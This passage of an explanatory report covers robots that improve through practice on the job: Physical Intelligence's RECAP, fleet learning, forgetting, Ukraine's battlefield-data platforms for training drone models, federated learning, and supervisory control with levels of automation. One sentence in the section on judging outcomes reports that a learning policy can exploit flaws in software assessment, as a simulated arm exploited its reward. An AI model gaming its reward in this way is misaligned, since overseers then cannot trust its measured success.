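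Corrections still fall short of what the theory assumes. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out in *π∗0.6* that an operator who takes over disturbs the robot's movement, that even experts intervene inconsistently, and that intervening does little to improve subtler qualities such as speed. For example, an operator can stop a shirt from sliding off the table but can't easily show the robot how to fold every shirt 10% faster.

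### Practice on the real task

The model π∗0.6, from the American company Physical Intelligence, therefore combines corrections with reinforcement learning. In a post accompanying the paper *π∗0.6* (2025), the company compares this to how a person learns to assemble boxes, through instruction, then coaching, then practice. Engineers start with a VLA trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, and then run the following cycle, which they call RECAP.

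The robot attempts the task many times, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function V, then learns to predict from the camera images how the attempt will end. Each step costs 1 point and a failure costs a large number of points, so in a successful attempt V is minus the number of steps left. Software uses it to compute the advantage of what the robot did over a stretch of N steps:

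A = (rewards during the N steps) + V(after) − V(before)

Say V is −300 when the robot picks up a flat sheet of cardboard. Fifty steps later the first folds are in place and V is −220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot has done better than expected. If it had dropped the sheet and V had fallen to −340, the advantage would have been −90.

RECAP keeps the bad actions, which most methods would discard or give less weight. The software labels each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage passes a threshold, and retrains the policy with this label as an extra input. Human corrections always get the positive label. When the robot is in use, the software keeps the label at "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that went better than expected in training.

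The tests used two arms fixed at a work surface, with three cameras. Amin and colleagues compared the final model with earlier versions. Only the comparison with the same model after demonstrations but before practice isolates the effect of practice. They measured throughput (successful completions per hour) and the success rate according to human raters.

| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
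|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up about 50% over two rounds |
| Folding varied laundry (measured on a button-up shirt) | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assembling a cardboard box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds |

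Success rates ended above 90% on everything except the varied laundry. Most of the doubling probably came from speed. If a robot succeeds in 80% of attempts at 150 seconds each, it completes 19 an hour. Halving the failures raises that to only about 22. To reach 38, the robot must also cut each attempt to about 84 seconds.

The amount of practice was modest. Each round for the T-shirts used 300 attempts on four robots without human corrections, so this improvement came from reinforcement learning alone. Each round for the boxes used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator, and throughput fell after the first round, then rose. In a separate test, the robot tended to fold a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, its success rate under a strict collar-up rule reached 97%. On the T-shirt task, two standard learning methods achieved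 far lower throughput than RECAP with the same data.

Physical Intelligence also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and used the box robot in a factory. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but with a success rate a little over 90%, the robot still fails at nearly one espresso in ten. The company itself chose the tasks, built the baselines and employed the operators.

### The successors of 2026

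*Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, concludes that reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale. Physical Intelligence took a slightly different approach with its next model, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in *π0.7*. During training, π0.7 receives extra information about each recording, along with images of intermediate goals, so that mediocre recordings help the model instead of making it worse. Physical Intelligence claims in *π0.7* (2026) that this one general model performs as well as specialist models fine-tuned for single tasks. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company credits the training recipe, not the architecture. That is plausible, since π0.7 uses the same 4-billion-parameter backbone as π∗0.6 and an action network of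 the same size.

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a larger fleet of 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, mixing cocktails and brewing tea. Their system updates the policy while the robots are working, whereas RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains and repeats. A single shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. The gains were largest on the tasks that take three to five minutes.

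*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026), which used up to 96 robots, reports the strongest result so far. The policy first learned from demonstrations and operators' corrections, then imitated only actions the robots themselves had performed. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It picks the closest matches, typically ten, adds a second of recording on either side of each, and uses these segments more often in training. The policy never imitates the failed attempt, which is used only to choose the segments.

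On a phone-packing task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, with 2 failures in 120 attempts instead of 25. Success rates across all five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. The test robots had supplied none of the training data, so the policy had not just adapted to the quirks of particular machines. Still, with 2 failures in 120 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, and the tests used the same kinds of objects and work surfaces as training. The method also needs at least one of the 96 robots to have succeeded at the difficult step, because otherwise the search has nothing useful to find.

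### How much of the human part has gone

Nguyen and colleagues group such systems by four mechanisms. They use *self-learning* to mean learning new skills from experience without losing old ones, and *self-adaptation* to mean responding to changes in the surroundings, the body or the user. *Self-optimisation* means improving existing behaviour, a narrower sense than usual. *Self-generation* means that the robot's software produces its own training data, rewards or tasks.

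The human contribution shrinks step by step in the last group. MimicGen turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000 by adapting them to new scenes. DemoGen needs one demonstration per task, and HumanoidGen needs none. Eureka has a language model write the reward, and RoboGen's software also proposes the tasks.

Much of this happened in simulation. The survey classes MimicGen and RoboGen as simulation work, and in Eureka's best-known result, its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. With DreamGen, a real humanoid performed 22 new behaviours after people had demonstrated only one pick-and-place task, and generated video supplied the rest of the training data. But this training took place before the robot went to work, so it doesn't show that a robot can improve itself on the job.

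Of the 32 entries in the survey's classification, eight describe systems that update while in operation, and only three of those are humanoids: TTT-Parkour, ResFiT and Robot-Trains-Robot. In all three, something external triggers the update. None of the self-generation entries updates in operation. Outside humanoids, the best demonstration of learning in operation is probably DayDreamer, in which an A1, the same type of robot that Kumar and colleagues used, learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour with no simulator. It later learned, within ten minutes, to withstand pushes. It did this by learning a model of its own movements and practising in that model between real steps.

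### Forgetting old skills

Training on a new task changes parameters that old tasks also use. Suppose folding and packing share a single parameter θ, folding works best at θ = 1 and packing at θ = 3, and the error for each is the squared distance from its best value. Training on packing alone moves θ to 3 and raises the folding error from 0 to 4. Training on both moves θ to 2, where each has an error of 1. In a large network, training can usually find settings that suit both skills, but only if examples of the old skill stay in the training data or something protects the old parameters.

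Amin and colleagues restart every round from the original pre-trained model and train on all the data collected for the task, because they found this prevents drift. Their tests measured each specialist on its own task, so they don't show whether the espresso model can still fold a shirt. Other systems store each skill in a small add-on to a frozen network. One of these, SkillsCrafter, still lost 16% on its measure of forgetting across 18 skills, and its average success rate was 52%.

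A robot's average success rate can also rise even though it has lost a rare skill. Suppose a robot needs its emergency manoeuvre in one run out of a thousand. If an update raises success in ordinary runs from 90% to 95% but destroys the manoeuvre, overall success still rises to about 95%. Nguyen and colleagues propose a rule that no update may make a protected set of safety skills worse, and they know of no humanoid system that enforces such a rule. The rule can't forbid all forgetting, because a robot with a new gripper has to unlearn how to grip with the old one.

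### Learning from a skewed sample

A robot's experience is a biased sample of the situations it must handle. Suppose a fleet packs 1,000 easy boxes with 95% success and 100 awkward ones with 40% success. If engineers keep only the successful attempts, awkward boxes make up 9% of the work but only 4% of the training data, so the next policy is trained even less on the boxes the robots handle worst. The search in *Learning from Fleet Experience* counteracts this by giving more weight to moments that resemble failures, while RECAP does so by keeping the failures in the data.

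Neither method helps with situations the robots never enter. If the delivery robot from the earlier examples has learned to pass every trolley on the left, it collects no evidence that the right side is now clear. Amin and colleagues concede that their system explores in a simple way, through random variation in the policy and human takeovers. A rising success rate can also mislead when a robot has some choice over its tasks, because the robot can raise it by avoiding hard ones.

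### Unsafe trials

On a real robot, every trial can break something. If one attempt in a thousand does damage, a practice round of 960 attempts, like the one with the cardboard boxes, has a 62% chance of at least one accident.

Most remedies restrict what the robot can try. ResFiT freezes the main policy and uses reinforcement learning to train only small corrections to it, which made it possible to train a real humanoid with dexterous hands. In Robot-Trains-Robot, a robot arm holds the learning humanoid and catches it when it stumbles. CBF-RL builds limits similar to those of run-time assurance into training, and a humanoid trained this way climbed stairs without a separate safety filter. TTT-Parkour moves risky attempts into a simulated copy, which is safe as long as the copy is accurate.

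These methods suit skills where mistakes do little harm. A cargo vehicle that tips over in practice needs some repairs, but a robot that learned when to fire a weapon by trial and error would have to make some wrong attacks. Real-world practice is therefore a far more acceptable way to improve a combat robot's driving than its choice of targets.

### Who supplies the reward, the resets and the new version

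People still do much of the work in the best systems. For π∗0.6, they judge every attempt, provide corrections and reset the scene for the next try. *Learning from Fleet Experience* removes the need for further corrections, but operators still label each outcome and reset each scene, and this work grows with the fleet. If 96 robots each finished an attempt every two minutes, people would have to label and reset 48 attempts a minute, which would occupy eight people at ten seconds per attempt.

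Resetting the task and judging the outcome are difficult to automate for different reasons. DayDreamer's robot needed no resets because getting up again was part of what it was learning, but a fixed arm can't fetch a phone that it has knocked onto the floor. Software can also assess the outcome. EVOLVE-VLA uses a trained network to estimate progress, and reached 20.8% success on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0% for ordinary fine-tuning. But a policy can learn to exploit errors in the software's assessment, as the simulated arm with the toy bricks exploited its reward. For this reason, one system that turns a model's explanations of failures into rewards kept a separate check on real success.

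Who decides to release a new version is also changing. With RECAP, engineers start each round of retraining and can test the result before they install it. Customers of Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), a service announced in October, upload their own recordings, start the fine-tuning and run the resulting model from the company's servers. The customer decides when to retrain, but the company decides when to replace the underlying model. In the two fleet experiments, the software sends updated policies to the robots during training, so people approve the procedure in advance but apparently not each version. Robots in the 96-robot fleet could be running different versions at the same time.

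## How combat robots are improved with battlefield data

The fleets in the previous section practised tasks that people could reset and repeat. An army collects far more recordings than those fleets did, but it can't repeat a mission under the same conditions, and its opponent is trying to make the next one fail. Even so, Ukraine has built a large system for training models on such recordings. Public descriptions of it are detailed enough to trace most of the steps from recording drone footage to updating the drone's software.

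### Ukraine's archive

Ukrainian units share drone video and target positions through DELTA, a battle-management system. DELTA also supplies most of the data for Avengers Labs, a platform that DELTA's developers built for training models for uncrewed systems. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published on 10 August 2026, that the platform's dataset contains 5 million annotated frames. These are single images with a label on each object of interest, such as tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones.

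The government opened the archive in stages. On 12 March, Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026) reported the defence minister's announcement that allies would be able to train drone software on the data. The August notice gave Ukrainian firms access, and on 24 August Britain signed an agreement to become the first foreign partner. Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reports that the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to submit proposals on 25 September. The companies will work inside a secure environment and cannot download the dataset. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) adds that Britain still had to choose the firms and Ukraine had to complete its export-control checks, so training did not begin in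 September.

Companies get the data for free but must license any software they develop with them to the Ukrainian army, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which summarises a New York Times report from November. Ukraina.ru, a Russian state outlet, wrote on 27 November that Denmark had also become a partner, but it is a hostile source and the claim needs confirmation from Denmark or Ukraine.

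The ministry describes the archive as five million frames, not five million videos as some reports say. Five million consecutive frames would make up only 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, or about 1,400 hours at one frame a second. In June 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, was going to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war. At 30 frames a second, that would be about 54 billion frames, over 10,000 times as many as in Avengers Labs. The 500,000-hour figure probably comes from the company, and it measures footage, not labelled images. A detector may learn less from hours of drone video of empty fields than from a few hundred well-chosen frames.

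Ukraine runs a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which uses software from the American company Palantir and focuses on detecting and intercepting drones. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access by 11 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry says dozens of AI systems are in use at the front. It also says it wants computer vision and AI on every drone there, which implies that many still fly without either.

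### From a recording to a new version

Machines collect most of the data. Drones film to scout and strike, and the recordings are a by-product. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* mentions thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, and the Ukrainian ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* refers to tens of thousands of combat flights. People still choose where the drones fly, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes the Dataroom's material as collected by service members.

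Somebody then has to select which data to keep. The ministry says it continues to add data with "practical value in combat conditions", and people have to judge what qualifies even if software does the sorting. Software could take over more of this step. A detector that uses the Avengers data already processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in DELTA, and according to the ministry it finds 70% of all enemy targets. But if the detector also chose the footage for the next round of training, the data would underrepresent the 30% of targets it misses.

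Labelling is probably the most laborious step. If a person needs ten seconds to mark the objects in a frame, 5 million frames take almost 14,000 hours, or nearly eight years of full-time work. Software can propose labels for people to correct, which is faster, but the people checking may be more inclined to accept plausible mistakes. The ministry has not explained how it divides this work. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes an experiment the army ran in 2026, in which soldiers had to enter the training images themselves and found it a huge job.

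Engineers choose the network and the kinds of object it should recognise, and a computer then trains it. According to Головне в Україні, a Ukrainian news site that also summarises the New York Times report, a company can pick categories such as trucks at night or tanks in winter, and a training run uses thousands or tens of thousands of images of one type. The company sends its model into the secure environment and gets it back with new parameters, while the recordings stay inside. This protects the archive, but because the company's engineers do not view the footage directly, they may find it hard to discover why a model fails. For instance, they may not notice that nearly all its examples of a certain truck were parked beside trees.

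The platform tests a model by counting its false alarms and the targets it misses. One company told the New York Times that its false-alarm rate during training was below 5%. 24 Канал's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* presents this as a threshold that models on the platform reach in general, although the company was describing only one system. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how rare the targets were, as with the person detector in the earlier example. A rate measured in training is also a poor guide to performance in new places or after the opponent has changed its equipment.

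Engineers can then install the model on the computer of an air, ground or sea robot. Most AI-equipped drones still need a person to confirm the target before a strike, according to Fakti.bg. By late September, LB.ua reports, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were training models on Avengers Labs, and three products from the platform were in use on the battlefield. The ministry had announced only six weeks earlier that companies could use the platform, so some probably had access before the announcement. The three products are the best evidence that the whole process works, but they don't show how much the robots improved, because the ministry has not published results for the same system before and after retraining. It also has not said how often new versions reach the front or who approves them.

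### Sending updates instead of recordings

Avengers Labs brings every model to one central archive, but getting footage there from near the front can be difficult. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* explains that video from active operations is often too sensitive to move or too large for a weak connection. Federated learning avoids moving the video. Each robot or command post trains a copy of the shared model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The U.S. Army's *AI-driven Soldier technology wins praise from engineering society* describes the same idea for mobile devices.

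The usual way to combine the changes is a weighted average:

θ ← θ + Σ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here Δₖ is the change computed at site k, nₖ is the number of examples used there, and n is the total for all sites. Suppose two yards with delivery robots share a model in which one parameter is 1.0. Training on 300 images at the first yard, mostly of snow, would raise the parameter by 0.4. Training on 100 images of dry ground at the second would lower it by 0.2. The weighted average change is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.25, so the new value is 1.25. The shared model has learned from both yards without either sending the other an image, but it may not suit either perfectly. The U.S. Army lists such differences in data between devices among the main problems in federated learning.

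Federated learning saves transmission only when the model update is smaller than the recordings it replaces. A detector with 10 million parameters at two bytes each produces an update of 20 megabytes, while an hour of video at 5 megabits a second takes up 2,250 megabytes. A model with 4 billion parameters, like those that control laundry-folding robots, produces an update of 8,000 megabytes, which is more than three hours of the same video. The recordings also still need labels. If they never leave the vehicle, either a soldier at the front labels them or the model learns from its own guesses, including the wrong ones.

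Synthetic data also reduce the need for recordings. Engineers build a 3D model of an object, and a computer renders thousands of images of it in different light and weather. The program that draws the object also stores its position, so the labels are exact and nobody has to add them by hand. Synthetic images are particularly useful when the opponent introduces a vehicle of which little footage exists, although they can show only what the engineers know about it.

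Companies are selling these methods faster than armies are reporting their use. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, wrote in July that militaries were increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning, which does not mean they were using it. In his feature for the trade magazine Army Technology, he credits AI with the more modest benefit of faster analysis during and after missions, which helps shorten the time between versions of a platform. People can use that analysis to redesign a drone even if the drone itself does not learn.

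The Swedish company Scaleout says its FEDAIR system can update models directly on drones, operators' tablets or command posts. It also says that models degrade quickly in war zones without such updates, which is plausible. The June 2026 news was a partnership between Scaleout and the French synthetic-data company AI Verse, not a deployment, as the Defence Blog headline suggested. Justin Neroda, a vice president at the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told Janes in an undated article that training at the tactical edge (close to the fighting) was "relatively non-existent" with current systems, though he expected it to spread.

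American work on synthetic data is also mostly in development. The Army Research Laboratory and the company Duality planned to train a first drone-detection model on simulated images and test it in virtual environments before any field trial, according to NextGenDefense. DefenseScoop reported in 2026 that the US Special Operations Command was still looking for a supplier of such images.

### Why war is a hard teacher

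Snow reduces a detector's accuracy, but an opponent deliberately looks for whatever reduces it most and does more of it, so the distribution shift in war tends to affect a model's weak points. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes an "intense cat-and-mouse game" over jammed radio frequencies, and drone designs in Ukraine reportedly change every six weeks, according to C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three year drone technology pact*. Self-play can't fully prepare a model for these changes because its simulated opponents don't include the Russian army. Russia is also collecting its own combat data, as 24 Канал notes.

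The time between recording and release can therefore matter as much as the quality of the model. For example, a detector might recognise 90% of vehicles that look as they did in training, but only 60% after the opponent has altered their appearance. If the opponent alters it every eight weeks and retraining takes six, the detector is up to date for only two weeks in eight and recognises 67.5% on average. Cutting retraining to two weeks raises the average to 82.5% with the same training method. In Ukraine, the ministry anonymises the data and deliberately delays their release to companies to avoid endangering its soldiers, which makes the examples older.

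Failed missions are also less likely to leave a recording. Suppose 100 cargo robots fail to arrive. Twenty get stuck in mud with a working radio link, and all their recordings survive. The other 80 lose the link and disappear, and soldiers recover recordings from only eight of them. The engineers have 28 recordings, of which 20, or 71%, are about mud, although mud caused only a fifth of the failures. If they retrain on these recordings, the robots will get better at handling mud but will have few examples of the more common failures to learn from. The 96-robot phone-packing fleet learned from the three seconds before each failure, but a destroyed vehicle often fails to transmit those seconds.

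Even when a recording survives, the attacking side usually labels the outcome. DELTA records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, according to the Ukrainian ministry. Units have reasons to overcount, and smoke or distance can hide what a strike did. Honest crews also make mistakes, and a model can learn them. Suppose the test images come from the same crews, and a tenth of the vehicles they labelled as military trucks were really civilian vans. A detector that identified every vehicle correctly would match only 90% of those labels, so it would score lower than one that repeated the crews' mistake and matched them all.

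The claim that software finds 70% of all enemy targets has a similar weakness. Calculating that figure would require someone to find every target, including the best-hidden ones. The ministry more likely means 70% of the targets that people found in the video, which would still be useful but is easier to achieve. The ministry does not give a false-alarm rate.

Enemies may deliberately stage some of what robots record. According to *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026), deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations. A person who falls for a decoy may realise it an hour later, but if a recording of the decoy goes into a training set with the wrong label, every robot that receives the next software version may make the same mistake. People therefore have to check where recordings came from and compare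 them with other evidence, which adds work and delay.

### Self-optimisation or fast redesign

Most of the improvements described in public sources come from people redesigning the robots quickly. The robots supply recordings and a computer adjusts the parameters, but people choose the missions, data, categories, network and test, and usually decide when to release the new version. Self-optimisation, in which the robot improves its own behaviour and people do less of the redesign, is further along in the factories and laboratories described in the previous section than in reported combat use.

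Much of the redesign involves no learning. When jamming makes radio control unreliable, engineers can connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable without changing any model. At an exercise called Flytrap, American and British soldiers tested counter-drone equipment alongside an engineer from the manufacturer, according to Microwaves & RF's *U.S. and British Troops Team Up with Industry*. A soldier explained what would make it work better, the engineer changed it, and they tested it again. The US Army is similarly refining its software for recognising targets from drones by asking an operational unit what works, as ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reported in October 2026. A live flight test was still to come.

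Machines could take over more of the work of improving combat robots without much publicity, since armies have little reason to announce it. The DELTA detector already does some of the sorting that analysts once did, and automatic labelling would replace another large part of the human work. But combat robots have a worse view of their results than robots packing phones, and even the best civil systems in the last section, which had cameras on every attempt and no enemy, still needed people to judge the outcomes.

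Armies can also improve a whole force by choosing among systems, without improving any single robot. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, established Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. In a letter of 19 October, which MeriTalk describes, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." The Pentagon plans to connect manufacturers directly with military units and to let regional commanders choose different mixes of machines. The project should lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027, but the letter doesn't give a date for when operational testing will start. Ukraine already tests new weapons in combat through a scheme called Test in Ukraine, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million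 frames* mentions alongside Avengers Labs.

Selection, which means buying more of the robot types that perform best, can improve a fleet quickly. If half an army's cargo robots complete 60% of their trips and the other half complete 80%, the average is 70%. Buying more of the better type until it makes up 90% of the fleet raises the average to 78%, even though no individual robot has improved. Identifying the better type is difficult, however. If each type makes only ten trips, the 60% type will do at least as well as the 80% type in about 22% of comparisons, by luck. Combat results are harder still to compare, because commanders may give the most trusted robots the most dangerous jobs, which can make a better robot look worse. Competitions and exercises allow a fairer comparison but don't include the real opponent. The letter's proposal to use combat, competitions and exercises is sensible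 if decision-makers keep the results from each separate.

### The people in the recordings

Reuters reports that foreign companies want Ukraine's data partly because it helps models recognise how people behave on the battlefield. Infantry is one of the categories in Avengers Labs, so some of the people in the footage were being hunted when they were filmed, and some died moments later. None of them agreed to have the footage used for training, and software trained on their movements may help to attack others like them. Civilians near the front can also appear in the footage. The published safeguards do little to address these concerns, since Ukraine's ministry says the anonymisation and delay are meant to protect its own forces.

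The main reply is that Ukraine is fighting for its survival. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister who opened the archive, argued that Ukraine had to beat Russia "in every technological cycle" and that this required good data. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, argues more generally in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. He says this will always conflict with international law to some extent. He was talking about AI weapons, but the argument applies at least as well to the recordings that train them. Defenders can add that an army has to film the battlefield anyway, that soldiers have never needed their enemy's consent to study him, and that a detector with poor training data would probably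 misidentify more people.

This is a strong argument for Ukraine's own use of the footage during the war, but it applies less well to uses after the war or in other countries. One of the first British projects under the August agreement uses Ukrainian data and buried fibre-optic cables to detect people approaching a defence site. The UK government lists protesters among the people the system is meant to keep out, and suggests prisons, airports and railways as later customers. The cables probably register vibrations rather than faces, so the loss of privacy may be small. But a protester outside a British base does not threaten Ukraine's survival, so a government that wants to use war data there needs a different justification.

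## How human control turns into supervision

People still do most of the work of improving combat robots, but their job in the field is changing faster. Someone who used to steer a machine now more often gives it a task, watches it work and takes over when it gets stuck. As far as outsiders can tell, driverless taxis have been given more freedom largely because they got better, which is the usual explanation for this change. But many attack drones in Ukraine steer themselves at the end of a flight because the pilot's radio link may fail.

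### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater work. In the 1970s divers were reaching their depth limits, remotely driven machines were still clumsy, and nobody knew how to build a fully autonomous replacement. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, therefore described ways to divide the work between a person and a computer. Their original table took up three pages, and later authors usually print a shorter version:

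| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; a person makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
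| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts without any human involvement |

Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, and level 6 puts the human on the loop. The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most when the operator doesn't answer. If the delivery robot from the earlier examples proposes a detour round the van while its remote operator is busy with another robot, at level 5 it waits for an answer, but at level 6 it sets off when the time runs out, even if the radio link has failed and the operator never received the proposal.

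A single number is too coarse for a robot that steers by itself but never chooses its own destination. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore gave separate levels to four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. These correspond to the four stages of the control loop. Here is a rough placement of a driverless taxi from the American company Waymo and a Ukrainian attack drone whose software can fly the final approach:

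| Stage | Waymo taxi in traffic | Drone under manual control | Same drone on final approach, link lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Processing | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Deciding | 9 | 1 | Target: 1; flight path: 10 |
| Acting | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The taxi is at level 9 for processing and deciding because its software contacts a remote assistant only when it detects a problem. The assistant then gives advice, which the software can reject. The scale covers computers that advise people but has no level for a person advising a computer. The drone moves from one end of the scale to the other during a single flight, leaving the pilot only the choice of target.

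The scale also wrongly implies that more automation always means less human control. A camera drone that hovers by itself when the pilot lets go of the sticks automates most of the flying, yet a beginner can point its camera far more precisely than with a drone that needs constant balancing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which the effects on operators depended on which part of the task the computer took over, which supports giving each stage its own level of automation. But Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models predict how operators behave in complex systems outside the laboratory. Engineers can use the grid to describe who does what, but not to determine which division of labour will work best.

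### Supervisory control and adjustable autonomy

In *supervisory control*, a machine with sensors, motors and a computer works by itself for short periods under limited conditions. A person monitors it and occasionally reprograms it or controls it directly. An early example is SUPERMAN, a robot arm system built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s. To teach it to unscrew a nut, the operator moved the arm to the nut, recorded that position, and entered commands to grip, turn 180 degrees and pull. If the pull met strong resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program went back and turned it again. Once the operator had saved the sequence, they could run it on any nut, in any orientation, by pressing one button.

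The operator could still take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Researchers call this *adjustable autonomy*, meaning the division of labour can change while the robot is working. A person can trigger the change, as with SUPERMAN, or the software can, as when a Waymo taxi sends a request for help.

The changeover can cause trouble. SUPERMAN's operator steered by moving a model arm that the real arm copied. If the model arm was pointing left when the program had moved the real one to the right, an instant switch would have made the real arm lurch. The software therefore had a separate takeover stage to align the two arms. A remote driver has the same problem when taking over a vehicle halfway round a bend while the steering wheel on the desk is centred.

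Supervision is also a different job from driving. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". But supervisors of many machines may have too much to do. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list ten problems people face when supervising networked military systems, including information overload and adaptive automation, in which the level of automation changes during use.

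### How many robots one person can supervise

A robot's *neglect time* is how long it can work acceptably without human attention. Its *interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can handle, called the fan-out, is

robots per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to while the first one works alone, and adding 1 includes the first robot. If a delivery robot works for 4 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one operator can handle 5 robots. If better software lengthens the neglect time to 19 minutes, the operator can handle 20. Each robot then gets 3 minutes of attention per hour instead of 12, although the operator is just as busy.

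In practice, robots' requests for help sometimes overlap. If both times vary at random around their averages, as queueing models usually assume, an average of one robot in a group of 5 will be waiting idle for the operator, and nearly three in a group of 20. Operators also need time to work out what each robot is doing when they switch to it. If that takes half a minute, the interaction time becomes 1.5 minutes, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3 in the first case and from 20 to 13 in the second.

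The word "acceptably" matters even more. Suppose the delivery company lets a stuck robot stand still for 15 minutes before anyone needs to look at it. The neglect time rises from 4 to 19 minutes and the fan-out from 5 to 20, but the robot is no better. A high ratio of robots to people can therefore indicate good robots, low standards or both.

The Lava regiment's supply run shows that the distance a vehicle drives by itself doesn't measure fan-out. An operator drove only 7% of the route but watched the whole trip, so the fan-out was one vehicle per person. Based on the 7% alone, and assuming constant speed, the formula would have given about 14. For one person to handle more than one vehicle, each vehicle would have to detect reliably that it needs help and stay safe until help comes.

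Operators can also command groups of robots. DARPA tested this with small flying and wheeled robots in its OFFSET programme, which held field exercises at US Army urban training sites. At the final exercise, in 2021, one team had a single operator direct a swarm of about 100. The operator assigned tasks to groups, and the software decided where each robot went. If one minute of interaction is enough for a group of ten, the operator in the earlier example could handle 50 robots instead of 5.

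Julie Adams and two colleagues, all members of the team, estimated the operator's workload from measurements taken during the exercise. The estimate often exceeded their threshold for overload, but the operator still completed the missions. The trial therefore shows that one person can direct about 100 robots for the length of an exercise, though not comfortably. The count of one operator excludes the people who maintained the robots and looked after safety. In March 2025, CSIS reported that swarming in Ukraine was still limited to small experiments.

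### From safety drivers to remote assistants

Driverless taxis provide the most detailed public figures on supervision. Companies first tested them with a safety driver behind the wheel, who watched the road and could brake or steer at any time. Waymo's taxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and remote assistants answer queries that the car sends. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant.

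But many of these vehicles are parked or charging. Waymo says its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, but does not give the average speed. If it is 20 miles per hour, about 1,200 vehicles are moving at any moment, or 17 per assistant. Each hour of driving then gets at most 3.5 minutes of an assistant's time. The true figure must be lower, because assistants sometimes wait for requests, and some also deal with collisions and emergency services.

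Waymo says its assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle, which makes them more like on-call colleagues than supervisors. If the software misjudges a situation without detecting a problem, it sends no request, and no assistant is watching. In a letter to Congress, Waymo also said it had never used remote driving. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the rules allow one exception, in which some American staff may prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour. The company said this had happened only in training.

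All seven companies that Senator Edward Markey asked, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to say how often their cars request human help, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report is openly critical of the industry, but its findings are based on the companies' own letters. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

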